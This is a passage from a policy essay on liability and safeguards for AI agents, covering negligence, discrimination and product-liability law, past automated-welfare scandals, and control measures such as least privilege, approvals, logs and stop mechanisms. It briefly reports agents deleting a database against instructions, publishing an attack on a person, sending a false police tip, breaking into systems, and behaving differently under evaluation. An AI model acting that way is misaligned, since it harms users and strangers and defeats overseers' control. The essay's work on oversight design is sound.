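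The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found Air Canada negligent because it owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and described the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quoted in Low, 2024).

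Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development, since earlier cases had concerned automated tools that followed a fixed program. The ruling is useful against companies that try to blame their software, but it is a modest precedent because small-claims rulings do not bind other courts, the chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt's loss was easy to calculate.

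A negligence claim also requires carelessness. If a company tests its agent thoroughly and the agent still makes a mistake that nobody expected, the person harmed may get no compensation. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or can explain itself.

The Thoms would face a further difficulty in suing a council. In *O'Rourke v Camden* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a homeless man could not claim damages for a council's breach of its duty to house him. He could only ask a court to review the decision. A family in the Thoms' position could also complain to an ombudsman, who can recommend but not order a payment.

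Agency law is only a partial guide to liability for AI agents. In law, an agent has authority to act for another person, the principal, who is bound by what the agent does within its actual or apparent authority. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it is not strictly an agent, though courts can reach a similar result by treating it as the deployer's tool. The comparison is least helpful when an agent exceeds its authority, as Replit's did when it deleted a live database against instructions. A principal may not have to answer for a human agent who does that, but the victim can then sue the agent personally. When the agent is software, there is nobody else to sue, which is a strong reason to make deployers answer for whatever their agents do with the access they have.

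Contract law is clearer when an agent buys or borrows something. Reed and colleagues mention a model law from the UN's trade law commission, which countries can adopt. It makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in a way the user did not intend. Under that rule, Mrs Thom would normally have to honour a £2,000 loan that her agent arranged. She might not have to if the agent had sent the same lender 40 applications in a minute, because the lender should have realised something was wrong.

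But a contract protects only the parties to it. Scott Shambaugh had no contract with the owner of the agent that attacked him online, and the Thoms have none with the company that trained the council's model. The council has a contract with its supplier, but software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay when their product fails.

### Discrimination law

Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruitment software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability, and others have since joined him. Discrimination law can help applicants much more than negligence law here, because they don't always have to prove that anyone was careless or prejudiced. Under the American rule on disparate impact, they can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group. The Spokesman-Review's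 *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact.

She also let Mobley argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone acting for them. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she did so partly to avoid a loophole. Without that theory, employers could hand their screening to a software company, which could then reply that discrimination law applies only to employers.

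In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify a much larger class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the claims are too expensive and complex to bring one at a time, according to Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. On November 10 Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the existing group. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday's main reasons were that each employer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications. Lin will hear arguments about the class action in March 2027.

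Workday denies discriminating. It says its tools consider only job qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that most of its customers have never used one of the three features in dispute. It may be right, but nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday's argument about differences between employers could be stronger for AI agents. Two housing offices might give the same agent different tools and instructions, and the agent might treat two similar families differently from one day to the next. This inconsistency may make it harder for the people an agent harms to show that they suffered the same wrong. If Lin breaks up the group, its members could still sue separately, but few people will pay for a software expert to find out why they didn't get an interview.

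Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* notes that many rejected applicants don't know an employer used AI, which may explain why there have been so few cases. The law is also less settled than the early rulings suggest. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases. In July Lin refused to let Workday take the question to a higher court straight away. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early on, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in its own enforcement.

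Even if Mobley wins, discrimination law would not cover many errors, because an agent that rejects people at random, or makes the same mistake about everyone, may treat all groups equally badly.

### Product liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that companies put on the EU market from December 9, 2026, including software such as AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every possible danger in the instructions.

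The directive addresses the responsibility gap almost directly. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive also reduces the problem of many hands, because an injured person can claim the full amount from either the company that built the product or the maker of a defective component. The two companies can then dispute how to split the payment.

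It also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Germany's new law goes further by letting courts order suppliers and other outsiders to hand over evidence as well, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

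The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless they come with one of those harms. If an agent in the EU renewed a drug that injured a patient, or deleted a family's photographs, its manufacturer could be liable, but the directive would not help someone an agent wrongly refused a job, a loan or a benefit. It also wouldn't have covered the deletion of Jason Lemkin's business database.

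Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland excludes this defence, but most countries are likely to keep it, and companies may rely on it heavily when a new kind of agent fails in a new way. Free software developed outside a business is exempt, so a volunteer whose code is used in a personal agent would not be liable under the directive.

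Some countries may miss the deadline for writing the EU's product liability directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished and five that had made no known progress. Germany finished in October. Ireland had published no draft by December 4, although its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of their country's law. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products and expects to report in late 2027 (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026)).

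In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's or user's fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). One European Parliament committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. The announcement came soon after the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble.

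The withdrawn directive would have made existing rights to compensation easier to use, including for some people whom the product directive leaves out, but it would not have created a right to compensation for every bad decision. Without it, an applicant who suspects that an agent refused her unfairly still has to prove it under her own country's ordinary rules.

### Three older failures

Automated systems were making decisions that seriously harmed people long before AI agents existed. Three government schemes show how long victims can wait when the remedy comes only after the harm.

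Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading the yearly income in their tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was unemployed and entitled to benefits. The government would then tell her to repay those benefits. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

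The Dutch tax authority made parents repay whole years of childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of small mistakes or unfounded suspicions of fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to help choose which claims to check, and one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From October 2013, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. When its records didn't match, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, often to an old online account, and treat a lack of reply as fraud. The state then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had been involved in about 22,600 other findings, of which 44% were wrong.

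| Scheme | People harmed | First harm | Time until refunds or general payments | Time until further compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | 2015 | 5 years | 6 years for the first settlement; 10 years for another A$475 million, agreed in 2025 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims, plus their children | 2005, with the risk model from 2013 | About 16 years, or 8 from the start of the model | The government was still assessing further losses in 2025 |
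| MiDAS | About 40,000 | 2013 | About 4 years | 9 years, when the state agreed to pay $20 million |

None of these systems was an AI agent. Robodebt used arithmetic, MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch model only selected claims for officials, who then treated the families harshly. An agent might have avoided some of the errors, because it could have read a letter explaining that someone had worked for only half the year, which an averaging formula can't do.

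AI agents' errors can spread the way these did. One fault produced thousands of wrong decisions before anyone stopped it, and the people accused had to prove their innocence, often without knowing what the system had done. MiDAS and the staff working with it made roughly 2,000 false findings a month for nearly two years. A nine-year lawsuit can compensate those people, but it can't do much to prevent more false findings in the meantime.

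People harmed by an AI agent's decisions may find them harder to challenge in court than the victims of Robodebt did. Everyone whose income the Australian government had averaged had the same complaint, so when the government conceded a test case in 2019, it effectively lost thousands of others. If an agent makes a different mistake in each file, its victims have no shared calculation to challenge.

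The three scandals are better evidence for outside checks before launch than for new rules on AI. Each scheme broke existing law, and officials in Australia had received legal advice in 2014 that doubted the averaging. Another rule would have achieved little, because the same officials could have ignored it too. An outside body with the power to examine the systems before launch might have achieved a great deal, because testing Robodebt or MiDAS on a few hundred old cases would have exposed the fault.

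### When the threat of paying works

In theory, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In practice the company pays for only a share, *q*, of the harm, so a precaution that costs *B* and would prevent harm *H* saves it money only if *B* < *qH*.

Suppose a private insurer's agent decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 1% wrong, costing each of those 100 customers £2,000. Better checks would cost £60,000 and halve the errors, preventing £100,000 of harm. If every wronged customer recovered the loss, the insurer would save money by paying for the checks. If only 12% did, about the share of refusals that patients and doctors appeal in Medicare Advantage, the checks would save the insurer only £12,000 in compensation, so leaving the agent alone would be cheaper. Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying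 damages by about eight, but English courts rarely award more than the loss.

*q* can be high only if victims can trace the harm to its cause. This is easy when an agent buys the wrong plane ticket, because the customer has a receipt, but much harder when an agent marks a family's application incomplete and never tells them, or when the agent belongs to a stranger. The EU's product directive helps by presuming that a product is defective if it lacks a means of logging required by law. However, the AI Act's logging duties don't take effect for at least another year, so until then the presumption often won't apply.

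The defendant also has to be able to pay. Air Canada could afford C$650.88 in damages, but a start-up with £1 million in assets loses no more from causing £50 million of harm than from causing £1 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the other £49 million. Governments can always pay, but they use taxpayers' money, and the officials who approve a bad system seldom lose any of their own. That may be one reason the prospect of lawsuits did so little to prevent the three scandals.

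Finally, for liability to replace rules, money has to be able to repair the harm. A refund with interest makes up for an overcharge, but money can't return a family to a home that the landlord has let to someone else, or make a stranger forget a leaked diagnosis. Two mothers told Australia's royal commission on Robodebt that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Courts can put a price on such losses, which may still encourage companies to be careful, but no payment can help someone who has died.

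An agent that orders groceries for a large retailer's customers meets all these conditions fairly well, and liability could reasonably be the main control on it. An agent that decides housing claims doesn't meet them, because its mistakes can go unnoticed, some are irreversible, and in England the affected family may have no right to damages. For high-stakes decisions like these, liability can support rules made in advance but can't replace them.

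### The case against early rules

Critics of early rules still have good arguments, and the EU's experience supports several of them. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it could not have known how agents built on language models would fail, whereas a court judges harm that has already happened. Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. A threshold such as 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations may soon include models that nobody considers dangerous and miss smaller models that are dangerous.

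Rules can favour large companies as well. An assessment that costs £200,000 takes 10% of the revenue of a firm with sales of £2 million, but only 0.02% if sales are £1 billion. Data protection law provides some evidence of this kind of effect. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of the apps that left were probably of little value, and a few may have been abusing people's data, but some of the apps that were never built would probably have been good.

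The most serious objection is that delay harms people who never appear in any record of incidents. If a prescription agent prevents ten dangerous gaps in treatment for every dangerous renewal it approves, keeping it off the market for a year does more harm than good. A patient injured by the agent can sue Doctronic, but a patient who runs out of tablets because the state is waiting for more evidence has nobody to sue, and probably doesn't know that an agent could have helped. Politicians therefore hear much more about the harm done by agents than about the harm done by delaying them.

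These objections are strongest against detailed technical requirements that apply to every agent. They are weaker against a duty to test an agent on past cases before it decides who gets housing, because such a test doesn't depend on how the agent works and costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Liability also has some of the same faults. Judges often know less about software than specialist regulators do, a large company can survive a four-year lawsuit more easily than a small one, and firms that can't predict how a court will rule may hold back useful products.

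Waiting for harm also makes decisions harder to reverse. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge wrote that people can't foresee a technology's effects when it is new, but by the time they can, it has become hard to control. If a council has dismissed its housing officers and a court then rules against the agent that replaced them, there may be nobody left to do the work.

Rules and lawsuits can also complement each other. Judges can use a rule that requires testing to decide what a careful deployer would have done, and legislators can learn from lawsuits which failures their rules don't cover. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would combine the two.

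### Insurance and schemes that end

A government can require anyone who deploys an agent for high-stakes decisions to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers. Victims can then be compensated even when a start-up can't pay. Insurance can also improve safety without a detailed rulebook, since an insurer can charge more for an agent that sends money without approval, or refuse to cover it.

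Insurers need to know how often agents fail, and nobody has good figures yet. They also need their customers' accidents to happen at different times. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of a £100,000 claim. If their failures are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and a year with more than 20 would come less than once in 500 years. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe £100 million in a week. The average cost is the same, but many insurers could not survive the second pattern. Some insurers are already cautious, and Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

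Governments could cover the largest losses themselves, or set up a fund for people who have nobody to sue. The product directive allows countries to use public or private money for such schemes when no one is liable or the company has gone bankrupt. Matthias noted that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A fund pays victims sooner than a lawsuit, but it weakens companies' incentive to be careful unless those with the worst records pay more into it.

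The other middle course is a trial with an end date, such as Utah's temporary agreement with Doctronic. It gives patients some of the benefit now and gives insurers and legislators the data they lack. Lawmakers can also put an end date on a rule, so that it lapses after, say, three years unless they vote to keep it. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that rules become outdated.

End dates are easy to postpone. By the time a trial finishes, the company has customers, patients have come to rely on the service, and the officials who approved it would prefer it to succeed. A council testing an AI agent on housing claims would do better to publish in advance the error rate at which its clerks will take the work back, and to keep enough clerks to do it.

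## What should the safeguards be?

A council that publishes the error rate at which it will take work back from an agent also needs safeguards that take effect before errors reach that rate. Three published designs cover most of the options. In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents, which its digital ministry described as the first of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The country's technology regulator revised the framework after comments from more than 60 companies, and the current version is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan,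 Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents, such as identity records and ways to reverse transactions. They compare these to traffic lights and number plates, which make roads safer whatever a driver's skill.

The designs differ on whether an agent should do sensitive work. The allied guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out renewing prescriptions. Singapore's framework includes agents that run a payroll and help recruit staff among its examples of good practice. The allied limit is a sensible starting point for an organisation that has not tested its agent, but as a permanent rule it would deny patients any benefit from an agent that had proved reliable. The guidance also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, so it seems to expect some organisations to go further.

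None of the three is binding, although organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. There is also little direct evidence. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and classed only one as empirical. The case for most safeguards therefore rests on incidents, experiments on related problems and experience in other industries.

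### Before the agent starts work

Every agent should have a named owner, who can change or stop it, and a written limit on its authority. Otherwise, its authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, cite an account of how this happens in finance. A firm introduces an agent to support decisions, then removes confirmations and raises thresholds one at a time, until the agent acts alone under controls meant for a cautious pilot.

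The limit should state the agent's tasks, the data it may use, the most it may spend and the date its permission ends. One of IMDA's examples is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything else. Because the credential covers a single payroll, the agent's authority ends even if nobody remembers to revoke it. The company's description of its own system shows that such a limit is practical, but not how many mistakes it prevents. The deployer should have to name the owner and set the limit, since it chooses what work to hand over.

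Testing an agent on its actual task guards against misjudgement, such as treating an eviction notice as proof of rent. The deployer runs the agent on past cases with the tools it will have in use, but without letting it send real letters or money. IMDA recommends checking whether the agent completes the whole task, follows procedure, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools in the right order. Testers should also tell it to do forbidden things, to check that the restrictions work. The allied guidance adds that an agent may behave differently when evaluated, and recommends varying its tools and level of autonomy.

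Past experience supports testing agents on the deployer's own cases. Claude's second attempt at running a shop went well in Anthropic's office and badly at the Wall Street Journal's, and teams of agents missed many more sepsis patients than a single agent did. But a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a dangerous mistake to be 95% confident that an agent makes one less than once in 1,000 cases. A small council may not have that many, so the provider should have to test the agent widely and share the results, while the deployer tests it on local and awkward cases. Both should test again after a significant change.

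Least privilege limits the damage when an agent exceeds its authority or an attacker takes control of it. The allied guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker who breaks into one of the agent's minor tools can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The guidance recommends checking permission for each action and issuing credentials that expire when the job is done.

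Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that works this way. Software outside the language model intercepts each proposed action, identifies the requester, the action and the record involved, and compares them with written rules. It blocks the action if the rules don't permit it or if the check itself fails. The checks each took less than 10 milliseconds, which suggests that speed is no reason to skip them. However, the prototype only simulates the verification of credentials, and its designers haven't yet connected it to the systems companies use to run agents.

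All three designs favour limits outside the model. Such limits matter because an agent can disobey a clear instruction, as Replit's did when it deleted a database. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have. That rule alone would not have prevented the Kiro outage at Amazon, because the engineer's own permissions were too broad. Providers should have to make narrow permissions possible, and deployers should have to use them.

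### Which actions need approval

Approval is meant to catch an error before it does harm. Under the allied guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This partly solves the problem with the approver level in Feng and colleagues' scale, where the agent has to recognise that an action matters. The solution is only partial because a council can require approval for every letter to a landlord, but not for a step the agent never proposes.

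Dayos, a Singapore software company described in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The method is good, but the example shows how easy it is to misjudge a request. Dayos treats a password reset as low-risk and reversible, yet a reset for the wrong person can give an attacker access to the account.

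A simple rule can help with losses that money can repair. Review an action when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $2,000 and each review costs $4. Without review, the average loss is $10 a payment. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors save $6 a payment, more than the review costs. If they catch only 20%, they save $2 and the organisation loses money on reviews. They must catch 40% to break even. Reviewers' measured performance varies so widely that an organisation should test its own reviewers, for example by planting errors.

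When reviewers catch too little, reducing the loss from each mistake works better than adding reviews. If the agent could do its job with a cap of $400 a payment, the average loss would fall from $10 to at most $2. If instead the organisation could recover nine-tenths of any mistaken payment, the average loss would fall to $1. Delaying payments by a day and messaging the customer gives someone who knows what she ordered a chance to object.

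The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they block correct actions. If they wrongly stop 1% of correct payments and each delay costs $300, that adds about $3 to the cost of reviewing each payment, and review then costs more than it saves even at a 60% catch rate. The catch rate also falls as the workload grows. An organisation that applied the rule to each action separately could order so many reviews that its staff did all of them badly. Organisations should start with the actions where review saves most, and stop adding reviews once reviewers no longer have time to read the files.

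Money cannot represent every loss, since no payment reverses a death or the loss of a home. If *L* depends on lost earnings, decisions about poor people will receive less scrutiny than decisions about rich ones. The deployer also has a reason to choose a low figure for *L*, because it pays for the review while somebody else bears most of the loss. Finally, an average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has the same average cost as the payments above, but a loss of that size could close a small company.

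For decisions about a person's health, liberty or home, the law should set a minimum level of review that deployers cannot waive based on their own calculations. If reviewers still miss most errors, the deployer should take the task back from the agent.

IMDA recommends giving reviewers short approval requests instead of long logs, which is sensible as long as each request links to the original documents. For high-risk actions, the framework suggests that reviewers give written reasons whether they approve or reject, so that approving is no easier than rejecting.

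The allied guidance proposes that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The sepsis experiments give little support for relying on the agents' approval, because having agents review one another's work did not close the safety gap.

### Identity and logs

When an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, he couldn't find out who owned the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier and linking it to a person or company that can answer for it. If the agent creates other agents to do parts of its work, the identifier can connect them too. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it for a legal claim, much as a vehicle registry does.

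The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that an organisation keep a register of approved agents, give each agent its own cryptographic keys, and refuse access to any agent not on the register. IMDA also wants a record of whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. An organisation can do all of this alone. Identifiers that work between organisations are harder to introduce, because they help only if others recognise them. Attackers could also steal these identifiers or use them to find valuable targets, and less anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

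A volunteer running free software may never register an agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace such agents without universal registration, using distinctive content that the company supplying the agent's model can later search for in its records. Simple phrases worked almost perfectly when owners were not trying to hide, and a version based on meaning held up against attempts to remove it. But the method needs a supplier with searchable records, so it would probably not find someone running a model on their own computer.

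Logs let people reconstruct what went wrong. They should contain the original material the agent read, each action it took, who authorised it and which rules applied at the time. The best evidence for keeping logs is that Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old transcripts. The agent should not be able to alter its log, and the allied guidance would hold any request to delete a log until a person approves. The guidance also warns that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful parts are hard to find.

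Providers should have to build the logging, and deployers should have to keep the logs long enough for people to appeal. Companies offering personal agents that deal with strangers should have to make sure that someone with a legitimate complaint can reach a responsible person.

### Stopping and undoing

Stopping an agent keeps an early error from spreading through later steps. The stop mechanism has to work from outside the agent, and software should trigger it automatically when the agent acts faster than people can respond. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and its owner needs 12 minutes to answer an alert, the agent can take another 120 actions in that time. A deployer could find its own figure through regular drills. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, argues that the need to detect failures in real time depends partly on the stakes and on whether the action is reversible. It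 also warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people with alerts.

Undoing an agent's actions requires preparation. The provider can save earlier versions of files, keep test data separate from live data and hold outgoing messages for a few minutes. The deployer can also schedule irreversible steps last. In the Thoms' case, the agent would gather the evidence and work out an award before anyone wrote to the landlord.

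Chan and colleagues point to banks, which already reverse fraudulent payments, and identify two drawbacks of undoing agents' actions. Merchants find it hard to plan if customers' agents can cancel orders unpredictably, and developers may take less care if someone else will fix the mistakes. They suggest charging for the protection through insurance. Their proposal provides a way to undo an action but leaves open when someone should have the right to demand it. For a public decision such as a refused benefit, that right should come from law, and the deployer should have to correct the effects of the decision as well as the record.

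### Incident reports, audits and withdrawal

Incident reports help other organisations avoid the same failure, and affected people learn from them that something has happened to them. Most of the delay in telling the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a reporting deadline would not have shortened the delay much without regular searches of the logs.

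Chan and colleagues propose collecting reports from people who deal with an agent, and from other agents, because the developer often cannot see the harm. They recommend considering confidential reports, which aviation uses to encourage openness, and warn that agents could flood the system with convincing false ones. The allied guidance concentrates on sharing information about threats among developers, governments and security teams, and has little on telling the person whose claim an agent wrongly refused. The law should require deployers to tell the regulator and the people affected about serious harm. Near misses are better reported confidentially, since companies will report more of them if they don't fear a fine.

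An outside audit guards against a company's temptation to judge its own agent too generously. The auditor needs the logs, the test results and the freedom to test new cases. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can find with this access. But certification can mislead. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than others, apparently because sites with something to hide had more reason to buy certification. Auditors of high-stakes agents should therefore have to publish their methods and answer to a regulator, and the companies they audit should not be able to veto their findings.

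A withdrawal rule guards against keeping an agent in use because removing it has become awkward. The allied guidance recommends reducing an agent's autonomy after failures but doesn't set a failure rate that requires this. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk it can accept. A deployer should therefore set its own limit before launch. If it accepts one serious error in 1,000 cases and handles 2,000 cases a month, it should expect two errors a month on average. At that error rate, six or more would occur in a month less than 2% of the time, so six would be a strong reason to stop using the agent. If an error could kill someone, a single one should be enough to pause the agent and investigate.

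Withdrawal can be partial, as when Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. Withdrawing an agent involves cancelling its credentials, preserving its logs and finishing its open cases. To prevent the loss of skills that IMDA warns about, a deployer could have staff handle some ordinary cases without the agent.

### The rules for a prescription agent

The table applies these safeguards to an agent that renews prescriptions and has passed tests on each drug. Its requirements are stricter than those in the later stages of Utah's pilot.

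| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's label and prescription history, and ask about side effects | Allowed | Every renewal needs this, and it doesn't change the treatment |
| Renew a low-risk drug for 30 days at the same dose, when the records agree and the patient reports nothing new | Allowed with notice to the patient, pharmacist and named doctor | Someone can probably correct a mistake before it does serious harm |
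| Decline a renewal and refer the patient to a doctor | Allowed with notice of when the doctor will reply | The patient may be about to run out |
| Renew a drug that needs regular blood tests, or any drug when the patient reports a new symptom or the records conflict | Needs a doctor's approval | A mistake could do serious harm, and the case calls for judgement |
| Start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance | Forbidden | These are new medical decisions or carry a high risk of abuse |
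| Add drugs to its own list, relax its own limits or alter its log | Forbidden | The agent would be removing the other safeguards |

The approval rule gives some support for dividing drugs by risk. In Utah's early results, neither reviewing doctor supported about 3% of the renewals the agent recommended. If doctors caught 60% of unsuitable renewals and each review cost $10, review would be worth its cost if an unsuitable renewal did more than about $560 of harm on average. Harm that large is plausible for a heart drug but less so for a mild skin cream. The 60% and $10 figures are only illustrations. An average is also a poor guide for a drug that does little harm to most people but occasionally kills, so a doctor should have to approve renewals of such a drug regardless of this calculation.

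A weakness of the fourth row is that it relies on the agent to recognise a new symptom. Software outside the model could send a case to a doctor whenever the patient answered anything but "no" to a fixed question about symptoms. This would catch the patient who mentions feeling tired, but it would also refer many people who had only had a bad week. The provider could relax this rule later if doctors found that a particular kind of answer was nearly always harmless.

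If nobody reviews a prescription renewal in time, the request should go to a duty clinician. A patient who takes her last tablet tonight could come to harm if the agent blocked the renewal and nobody followed it up. OpenAI tells developers to block a risky action if the review times out, and IMDA likewise recommends refusal when supervisors are unreachable. That advice is right for a payment that can wait until morning.

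### Law, standards and contracts

Law should set the duties that protect people who have no contract with the deployer, provided those duties don't depend on how a particular agent works. Technical methods change quickly, so they fit better in standards. Contracts can settle what companies owe one another. The table divides the safeguards for high-stakes decisions on that basis.

| Safeguard | What the law could require | What suits standards or contracts |
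|---|---|---|
| Owner and limit | A named owner and a written limit for each agent | The form of the record |
| Testing | Tests on relevant cases before launch and after major changes | Sample sizes and scoring methods |
| Least privilege | No more access than the task needs | Types of credential and software check |
| Approval | A short list of actions that need a person or that no agent may take | Thresholds for losses money can repair |
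| Identity and logs | A way to find who is responsible, and logs kept for a fixed period | Formats for identifiers and logs |
| Stopping and undoing | A stop that the deployer tests, and a duty to correct wrong decisions | Response times and refunds between companies |
| Incident reports | Notice of serious harm to the regulator and those affected | Confidential sharing of near misses |
| Outside audit | Audits by someone independent, with access to the logs | Detailed test methods and suppliers' help |
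| Withdrawal | A regulator's power to suspend the agent, and a plan for continuing the service | Error limits for each task and notice periods |

Because small deployers have little bargaining power, the law should also require providers to give deployers the access and information they need to carry out their own duties.

The main objection is cost. Suppose an agent saves a clinic $5 on each of 2,000 renewals a year, or $10,000 in total. An annual audit costing $20,000 would be twice the saving. A company handling two million renewals would pay only one cent per renewal for the same audit. The clinic might then keep a slower service that also makes mistakes.

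This is a good reason to share the expense and to vary the duties with the stakes. One audit of a provider's agent could serve all its customers, with a shorter local check at each clinic. An agent that reorders stationery needs little more than a spending cap and an owner. Several safeguards also cost little, since naming an owner takes a few minutes and checking a permission takes milliseconds. Human review and outside audits are expensive, so the law should reserve them for decisions that can seriously hurt someone. If an agent making such decisions saves money only when nobody checks it, the deployer is saving money partly by shifting risk onto patients or applicants.
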